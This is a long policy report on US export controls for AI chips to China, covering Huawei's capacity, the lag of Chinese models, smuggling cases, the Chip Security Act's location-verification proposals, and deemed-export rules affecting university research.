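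Huawei's Ascend 950 calculates more than three times as fast as the H20, which American officials blocked in April 2025, though buyers wanted the H20 mainly for its memory. The H200 is still twice as fast as the Ascend 950. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing left waiting in Hong Kong have about 80% as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026, so Beijing is giving up a great deal of capacity to become self-sufficient.

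Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing. Its supplier, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, cannot fit transistors onto a chip as densely as TSMC can, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese substitutes for those machines until after 2030. Until then, Huawei can make its chips larger, which raises costs and causes more defects, or design them for less precise arithmetic, which many AI programs tolerate. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips will not use that method before 2030, about two years after Nvidia's are due to adopt it.

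Huawei is also trying to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, in which neighbouring chips exchange data quickly and distant ones more slowly. This design works less well when a program has to move data across the whole system. Taking all this into account, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

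Such forecasts can quickly become outdated. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that Huawei would release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, nine months earlier than planned. At the event where it announced the change, Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. It has been looking for buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but it has few chips to spare for them while it cannot supply its home market. Oracle's January 2025 prediction that the Diffusion rule would give most of the world market to Chinese suppliers looks wrong for at least the first two years.

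At home Huawei has done much better. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. In June, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reported that Huawei and a smaller designer, Cambricon, would probably dominate sales of chips for Chinese AI servers. These gains are real, but Huawei may lead simply because two governments have kept its main competitor out of the market.

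Even Global Times, which has reason to play up Chinese progress, has reported limits to domestic chips. Chen Jing, an analyst at a Chinese research institute, told the paper that these chips can already do much of the work of running finished models. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Chen expected existing H20s and H200s to sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to twelve months, but expected the companies to have trouble when they need larger clusters for their next flagship models.

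The controls on chipmaking equipment have a visible effect, since Huawei has plenty of customers and cannot make enough chips for them. The effect of the ban on selling finished chips is harder to judge. A critic could support the equipment controls but oppose the sales ban, on the ground that the ban gives Huawei customers it would not otherwise have. But the two controls depend on each other. If Chinese laboratories could buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked, SMIC's problems would still affect Huawei but would hardly affect Chinese AI.

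### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese laboratories are much closer to their American competitors than Huawei is to Nvidia. The best Chinese model that outsiders can test thoroughly is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its trained parameters.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the model's lag as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model to score as well on an index that combines many tests. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, that closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The lag therefore falls with each Chinese release and grows until the next one. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95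 days behind when its weights came out in July, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index, and 4.4 months behind on data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks models can complete. These figures cover open models in general, but the strongest are Chinese. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

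For a security rule, skill at cyberattacks is more relevant than average performance across all subjects. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their work, which included measuring how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the best open model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

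Kimi K3.1 Pro then did considerably better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated networks and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June, a lag of four or five months. AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months in July and six to ten months for most of 2025, and it thinks the July range still broadly holds.

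The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reads the latest results quite differently in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). The article starts from a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro comes twelfth with 47. Yet the same Kimi model came fourth on the version of the index that the firm used until late October. The newer version has more private questions, more scientific research tasks and more real software engineering. 祁 thinks the older tests hid a weakness in long, independent work.

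That is plausible, since a laboratory can prepare for a public test more easily than for a private one. But a change of test doesn't show that the Americans have pulled further ahead. Mozilla's figures suggest the opposite, with the length of task that open models can manage doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that some of those may have reached the same scores earlier, so the true American lead could be longer.

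### Why the gap is so small

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is smaller than the 25-fold difference in output between chipmakers, which partly explains how the lag between the two countries' models can be only a few months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. China's share is larger than Huawei's output alone would suggest, and foreign chips probably account for much of the difference. A laboratory also needs only a fraction of its country's chips to train one model.

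Critics see the remaining gap as proof that the controls failed. According to 祁, Chinese developers made up for scarce computing power with better algorithms and more efficient training. If so, the United States gave up billions in sales for a lead of a few months, and may also have pushed its competitors to become more efficient. Mueller expects AI to develop gradually over decades, and on that view such a lead is nearly worthless.

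Supporters of the controls answer that the lag would have been even shorter without them, and that it understates the American advantage. A follower can learn from the leader's published research and released products, so it may stay close on test scores while serving far fewer users or running far fewer experiments. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in July for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, noted that Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens, or word fragments, for Kimi K3. Some versions of the leading American models cost less, which is surprising because anyone can download Kimi K3 free. Scarce computing power would explain the price, but so would the size of the model, which is too large for an ordinary computer.

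McGuire also thinks that China keeps up by using American technology. The White House said in July that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories. The second charge is about distillation, where a developer puts hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire points out that Kimi K3 often calls itself Claude when users ask what it is. This is some evidence of distillation, but the model could also have learned this from the many Claude conversations that people have posted online. By McGuire's own account, distillation replaces only part of training, so it cannot explain all of Kimi K3's performance.

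Renting computers abroad is separate from smuggling, and BIS had no general licence requirement for it before November 2026. Castro writes that Chinese companies still seek Nvidia's most powerful chips this way. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

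The explanations imply different policies. If Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones mainly because they are efficient, tighter rules will add costs and achieve little. If they depend on rented or smuggled chips and on other companies' models, the small gap is a reason to cut off that access. The November rule on foreign data centres offers a test. McGuire's explanation will look more plausible if the lag grows noticeably in 2027 while officials enforce the rule, and the critics' explanation will look more plausible if Moonshot's next model is again two or three months behind. The test is only a rough one because American laboratories may speed up for unrelated reasons.

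### Smuggled chips

Because smugglers hide what they do, most estimates of the trade are indirect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $25,000 each, the price assumed earlier for an H200, that would be:

$3 billion ÷ $25,000 = 120,000 chips

This equals about 16% of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. The share would be different if the shipments contained newer chips or complete servers, and Malaysia is only one route. Customs records show the declared type and value of goods, which is weaker evidence than finding the chips in a Chinese data centre.

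Court cases cover fewer chips but give firmer evidence. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Investigators described a warehouse where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The department made the case public on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The timing gave critics a clear example of inconsistent policy, though the owner had broken the law in force at the time.

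A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the conspirators had used dummy machines to deceive inspectors. An indictment is only an accusation, so it is weaker evidence than the guilty pleas in Texas. If the allegation about dummy machines is true, it shows that inspectors who only count machines can be fooled, a problem that location verification is meant to solve.

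### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company, has attracted more attention than any of these defendants, but the authorities have established much less about it. According to reports that Castro cites, it bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, and US officials suspected it of helping Chinese customers get around the controls. Commerce Department inspectors visited a Malaysian site in 2024 and reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, which made them suspect it was headed for China. Equipment would also still be in its boxes at a data centre that was waiting for a building or a power connection.

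In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

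Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count all its chips and check its compliance. Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore's investigations of Megaspeed and six other people were continuing in November.

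News organisations have also reported that American authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for Beijing, which Beijing denies. Reuters could not verify the allegation, and its sources said that American intelligence agencies were still trying to work out her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. Neither the American timeline nor the Singaporean findings establish that Megaspeed sent any chips to China.

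At least five months passed between the start of the investigation and Nvidia's decision to stop selling, and Commerce still had to ask Nvidia who had bought the chips. Critics who, like Castro, prefer targeted enforcement to wider rules should want BIS to have the staff and records to act faster.

### Huang's two accounts

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes, too much to carry off in a backpack, and that customers monitored themselves carefully. In December 2026 he testified before the Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips." He added that the supply chain was "complicated and vast". Caro compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia had built a business in which it never needed to know where its chips ended up.

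Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Huang had lied. The timing gives some grounds for suspicion, since Commerce asked Nvidia for the Megaspeed records in the same month as Huang's first statement. But the dates don't show whether the request came first, whether Huang knew about it, or whether anyone at Nvidia then had proof of diversion. The first statement was still far too confident, because a company that does not track its chips cannot rule out diversion, and professional freight workers can move heavy servers.

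Nvidia used to argue that officials were responding to a problem nobody had seen. The new account rules out that argument but leaves the broader criticism intact. It also helps critics in one respect, because they can now cite Nvidia's own chief executive for the claim that restricted chips reach China.

### The same smuggling, two conclusions

Scott told the hearing that if chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". The reasoning is that smugglers take such risks only because Chinese buyers cannot get enough chips legally. Smuggling is therefore a sign that the controls hurt those buyers, and each shipment that officials stop hurts them more.

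Critics conclude from the same shipments that controls burden honest companies while determined buyers still get their chips. In their view, stricter enforcement only moves the trade elsewhere. Mueller makes the same argument about the controls in general.

Smuggling alone doesn't show whether the controls work, because every ban on a valuable product leads to some. Their value depends on how much gets through compared with what buyers would have bought legally, and on how much it costs to stop the rest. Huang's estimate of $50 billion a year for the Chinese market gives a rough scale. The $3 billion that apparently passed through Malaysia is 6% of that, which suggests the controls are leaky but still useful. But Huang had a commercial reason to make the market sound large, and a full count would include other smuggling routes and rented computing power, which might raise the share considerably.

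### China without the controls

None of these comparisons can settle the matter, because nobody knows what Chinese AI would look like if the United States had never imposed the controls. Huang's figure of $50 billion allows a crude guess at how much computing power China could have gained. At $25,000 a chip, that sum would buy two million H200s a year, with nearly three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026. But Nvidia might not have had that many chips to sell, and Beijing might have told its companies not to buy them.

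Beijing held back most H200 imports after export controls were eased in January 2026, so researchers could not see whether Chinese models would catch up if laboratories bought the chips in large numbers. Comparing China before and after 2022 is not much help in judging the controls' effect either, because the modern AI boom began within weeks of the first rule.

The lag of two to seven months therefore results from American controls, Chinese evasion, Beijing's own purchase restrictions and the skill of laboratories in both countries. With free access to Nvidia's chips, Moonshot might have matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, or it might have released much the same model at about the same time as it actually did. Free access would also have left Huawei with fewer customers.

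## Technical evidence on checking where chips are

In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after it approves an export. The bureau can send inspectors, but dummy machines allegedly fooled them in the Super Micro case. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to keep checking where chips are after a sale. Critics see this as a further kind of overreach because the government would influence how a chip works as well as who may buy it. Whether they are right depends more on engineering than it did in the earlier disputes.

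### Three versions of the bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in the House in May 2025. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have had 180 days to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a milder version in March 2026, which Rehman quotes and criticises in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Huizenga offered a third version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

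| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Method | Location verification, technique left open | One of about four, including inspections and pings | Inspections, company statements, pings or another reliable method |
| Feasibility | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" at enactment | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as it fits the recommendations of a prior study |
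| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |
| Stronger checks later | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Most of these changes favored the industry. Under the June version, an exporter might never have to change a chip's software, because Commerce could accept regular inspections at the buyer's site or a signed statement from an American company that it still controls all its chips. A "ping", in which the chip answers a signal over the internet, is only one option. Large American cloud companies would probably choose the signed statement, which would again give them an easier route than their foreign competitors.

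The feasibility language matters because critics say the checks may be impossible. Under every version, Commerce could demand only techniques that were already feasible when the bill became law. Under the June version, it would first have to study methods for up to 210 days, then recommend ones that are technically feasible, cost-effective and consistent with American technology leadership. It would also have to publish a draft rule by day 270 and ask for public comment, which BIS did not do for the AI Diffusion rule. Commerce could waive the checks altogether, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers cannot deal with competing foreign chips. The requirements would not cover gaming cards, chips inside the United States or factories that make other companies' designs, such as TSMC's.

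Rehman, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the bill has become too weak. The inspections are only "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman also calculates that stronger checks might not arrive until about four years after the bill passes.

### Does the bill allow a kill switch?

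The May 2025 version of the *Chip Security Act* gave critics good reason to worry about remote shut-off. It would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and then to require any method it judged appropriate. In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' revised draft (2025) dropped that study and added a clause, which Huizenga kept in June, saying that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a feature that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

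CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the draft bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, but neither the July nor the June wording goes that far. The bill would neither order Commerce to require a kill switch nor forbid one, and the June version lets Commerce add "enhanced" mechanisms later. The June draft also weakened the cybersecurity protection, which in July covered any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity and now covers only one that would "meaningfully undermine" it. Critics who say that the bill mandates a kill switch are wrong about the current text, but they could fairly ask for an explicit one-sentence ban.

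### How a delay limits the distance

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track these chips, because its signals hardly penetrate a data centre and are easy to fake. Most supporters of pings prefer to measure a delay:

1. An operator sets up a "landmark" server in a known place, for example Kuala Lumpur.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
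3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so half the delay counts:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km ÷ 2

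If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. A cautious operator could allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and use a limit of 1,500 km.

Even a circle that large can be enough to rule out China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur, is roughly 1,900 km away, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in China, even with the cautious limit. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

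The measurement can only overestimate a chip's distance. Cables seldom run straight and network equipment adds delays, so a chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance the delay allows. A dishonest owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore concludes in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delays are harder to fake than satellite positions. Delays are also much less precise, though IAPS thinks they are precise enough for export enforcement.

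A slow reply to a ping is ambiguous, since the chip may be in China or merely on a congested network. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the boxed equipment in the Megaspeed case could not have answered a ping, whatever its owner intended. Pings would have helped more with the alleged Super Micro deception than with the doubts about Megaspeed, because a dummy machine could not have produced a real chip's signature.

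The method also assumes that the key stays secret and the landmark servers can be trusted. Even when it works, the operator learns where a chip is but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which would pass the check whether it served an American company's customers or belonged to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. Pings could expose physical smuggling, but BIS would still need its November 2026 rule on data centres to deal with rented computing power.

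### What has run on real chips

An H100 can already prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, and companies use this feature commercially. Researchers have used it to demonstrate delay-based location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They ran their landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres, so they did not have to build their own network. Transformer gives no figure for how closely the demonstration located the chips. The demonstration is good evidence that the parts work together on a chip that smugglers want, but it does not show how often the system would make mistakes.

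James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation confirms that the processors contain the key needed for location checks. If so, exporters could add the checks to many existing chips through a software update. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives funding from the institute.

In December 2025 Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, and that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. An honest customer has no reason to deceive its own software, but a smuggler would turn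 it off or try to fool it. Fleet Intelligence therefore makes it hard to argue that Nvidia cannot collect location information from willing customers, but it does not show whether Nvidia could get accurate information from smugglers.

The fullest independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favours pings over video inspections, inventory software and asking buyers to mail in their chips, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects such a system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" which have had too little attention. Much of the argument about feasibility comes from people expecting different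 things of the same check. A system that is too unreliable to convict anyone may still help BIS decide which warehouses to inspect.

### Untested at scale

John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's main trade group, opposed the bill on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". That was a reasonable description of the May 2025 text, but it fits the version the committee passed three weeks after his statement much less well, because on-chip checks had become one option among several.

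The association and six other trade groups had made a longer case in a July 2025 letter to the committee. They argued that nobody had tried the technology across tens of millions of chips or against people determined to defeat it, and that some data centres have little or no internet connection. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, to study the methods before Congress required any.

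The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this demand a "Catch-22" because companies cannot test a system worldwide if they refuse to deploy it. The fund points out that engineers have measured network delays for decades and that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use. It also notes that the bill allows inspections for data centres without an internet connection.

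The trade groups are nevertheless right about what a small trial can prove. Suppose that researchers test 100 chips and every one passes. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this situation, which says that the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of tests:

3 ÷ 100 = 3%

If exporters then applied the same check to a million chips, up to 30,000 chips that are where they should be could fail. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees for the bill, so each would have up to 3,000 false alarms to investigate, on top of writing rules and processing licences. The real figure might be far lower, since an operator can repeat a ping many times and keep the fastest reply, but a trial of 100 chips is too small to show whether it is.

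A larger trial would help with that problem but not with all of them. Thousands of chips in one data centre share a network connection, so failures tend to come in groups, and a test in a few well-connected places would miss a country where most replies are slow. A trial with cooperative owners also wouldn't measure how well the system resists cheating. To test that, Commerce would have to pay skilled attackers to try to defeat the system, and even if they failed, that would give only limited assurance that a foreign intelligence service would fail too.

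To get around the Catch-22, CSET proposes that regulators first let each company use whatever method it prefers, then compare the results before deciding whether to require a particular one. The June version would allow this, since Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. But Commerce would have only about five months between the report to Congress and the final rule, which is a short time to learn from a worldwide trial.

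### Representative Foster's account

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account of the industry's doubts in November 2026. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", though "they never put anything in writing".

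This account of private conversations comes from one person, who wants the bill to pass. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to comment or confirm, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also notes. Both summaries come from the same interview, so neither corroborates the other.

The account is plausible, however. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Before the bill's introduction, Foster told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts agreed.

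Even if Foster remembers the conversations exactly, Nvidia and its trade association may not have contradicted each other. The association represents many companies, and Nvidia may be able to do something that a smaller chip designer cannot. An engineer who says "we can do this" may also mean that the company could write the software, not that the software would stop a smuggler. Foster's account therefore weakens the claim that the checks are infeasible much more than the claim that they are unproven.

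### Cost

The trade groups also called the bill's requirements burdensome, and Neuffer called them "complex, costly, and unproven". The supporters' figures are low. By IAPS estimates that Transformer reports, the software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million, and a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year:

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million
500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

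Nvidia took in the larger sum about every 15 minutes, on average, in the quarter to October 2026. Rented servers like those in the H100 demonstration might make the network even cheaper.

These figures leave out most of the labour. Somebody has to keep a record of where each chip belongs, update it whenever an owner moves or sells one, and investigate every chip that stops responding. A company that chose inspections would also have to pay people to travel to data centres. CSET, which counted more of the costs, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and finds that pings become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. The fixed costs could burden smaller designers such as AMD the most.

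The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the cost to BIS would be $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It does not count conditions on a licence as a mandate, because no exporter is entitled to a licence for these chips. The only cost to companies it estimates is that of a duty to supply information, which it expects to be less than $214 million a year. The estimate therefore leaves out the cost of the location checks themselves, and neither side can use it to show what they would cost the industry.

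The objection that there is too little time was stronger in 2025 than it is now. A major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years, far longer than the 180 days originally allowed. But the June version does not require physical changes to hardware, and IAPS thinks the software could be ready in as little as six months. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly lists checks that policymakers could put in place in about a year.

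### A new weakness in the chip

Any feature that lets an outsider communicate with a chip is a potential target for attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes built-in access for governments, worries that a hostile state could find a flaw in the location software and learn where American military or infrastructure chips are. A worse flaw might let it disable them. The Center adds that flaws would remain in older chips, and that attacks could affect hospitals and safety systems.

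Nvidia raised a similar concern in 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips. It stated that its processors contain no kill switches or back doors (hidden ways in) and that adding either would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that delay-based checks don't require a kill switch or a back door.

In a location check, the chip signs a random number and sends it back. It does not reveal the data it is processing or accept a command to shut down. A kill switch has to accept such a command, so anyone who learned to forge it could shut down the chip. An attacker who defeated a well-designed location check would gain much less, perhaps the ability to hide a stolen chip or find somebody else's.

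The condition "well-designed" is important because careless programming can let attackers in through an otherwise harmless feature. The exemption for chips inside the United States only partly protects American owners. They would have no legal duty to run the checks, but a flaw in the software would affect them too if Nvidia shipped the same version to everyone. The company could maintain separate software for exports, at some cost, or let American owners switch the feature off.

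Critics also fear that a location check will be a first step towards stricter controls. The strongest evidence for this is that Foster, who supports the bill, intends to introduce a stricter one in 2027. Under that bill, advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would be checked before they could connect, which is much closer to a kill switch than anything in the June version. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also cites a January 2024 proposal from the research organisation RAND for chips that would do only a limited amount of work before their owners had to renew a licence. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would apply directly to both proposals, but Congress could accept that objection in full and still pass a bill that only requires location checks.

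### The Clipper chip

The centre cites the Clipper chip as a historical warning. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Each message carried an extra block of information, the Law Enforcement Access Field, that would let the government recover the key and listen. Officials assured the public that the design was secure. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in it. Political support collapsed, and hardly any products ever used the chip.

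Blaze had found a way for users to forge the extra block, so that they could keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The centre is therefore wrong to write that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the back door. The episode is a better example of the people a government wants to monitor evading the monitoring, while everybody else puts up with it, than of criminals getting in through a government's back door. Location checks could fail in the same way.

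The comparison is weaker in other respects. The Clipper chip was designed to give officials with the right keys access to private conversations, whereas a location check doesn't let anyone read anything. Advanced chips are also harder to replace than Clipper, whose users could switch to other encryption software. The comparison fits Foster's planned operating licences better, because they would give the government power over what an owner can do with the chip.

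Both schemes depend on buyers accepting a feature they did not ask for and that mainly serves a government. Clipper failed commercially as well as technically, which gives some support to the industry's last objection, that foreign customers will oppose the checks even if they are safe.

### Whether buyers would accept it

Neuffer warned that rushed requirements could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Although a ping reveals only a rough location, a foreign government might still be wary of software that Washington required in its data centres, and might reasonably wonder what the next update would do. Chinese authorities raised their questions in 2025, when the bill was only a proposal, so even discussing the checks may do some harm. But Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so its complaints are weak evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia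 or Poland would react.

For now, those buyers have little choice, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for its own market. If that changes, a ministry that dislikes the checks could turn to Huawei instead. Several years without abuse might have reassured it by then, or a single scandal might have deepened its distrust. Supporters could make reassurance more likely by adopting CSET's proposal for an independent organisation, certified by BIS, to run the servers, so that neither the US government nor a chipmaker would control them directly.

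A buyer will also compare the checks with the other rules it faces, such as the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. If Commerce approved larger orders from companies that agreed to answer pings, many of them might welcome the checks, and American chipmakers could make sales they would have lost under country-wide limits. Under Huizenga's June version, Commerce would recommend where it could relax the export rules in this way but would not have to relax any, so buyers would have to accept the checks before knowing what they would get in return.

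## Effects on universities, open models and AI research

The Chip Security Act would exempt chips inside the United States, so its location checks would barely affect American researchers. Other security rules affect them more directly. Export law restricts what they may show foreign colleagues, and the AI Diffusion rule would have restricted where companies could send their trained models. Some laws and bills also impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, usually 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

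### Foreign students in chip laboratories

A professor in the US who explains a controlled chipmaking process to a Chinese student makes a deemed export, which generally needs a licence if sending the same information to China would need one. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees. BIS lists universities among the typical users of deemed-export licences.

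Most university work is exempt from the requirement as fundamental research, meaning basic or applied research whose results the researchers are free to publish and normally would. Ordinary teaching is exempt too. A Commerce Department brochure posted by Cal State East Bay gives the example of a professor teaching a graduate course on designing and manufacturing very high-speed chips to a class with many foreign students. The professor needs no licence, because export rules do not cover what universities teach in their catalogue courses and the associated teaching laboratories.

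Suppose a Chinese doctoral student takes that course and then joins the professor's project on a new type of transistor. The group plans to publish everything, so the student can see all the results. Then a chip company offers the laboratory its confidential manufacturing recipe so the group can build better test chips. The recipe did not come from the group's research, and the company forbids anyone to publish it. If the recipe is on the control list for China, the university needs a licence before the student may read it. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* lists a similar case, in which a sponsor or collaborator supplies controlled technology, as a reason for researchers to contact the university's compliance office.

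The university can apply for a licence and wait, but the government's 90-day limit on licence decisions excludes several kinds of delay, so the student could lose a semester. The professor could instead give that part of the work to somebody else or decline the recipe. Only an application would appear in licence statistics, so even complete statistics would understate the effect on research.

Stony Brook tells its researchers that most university research does not involve deemed exports. Such guidance is useful evidence of how far the rule reaches, but it doesn't show how many students have waited for a licence or been refused one. The case that deemed-export rules seriously slow chip research therefore rests on plausible examples like the one above.

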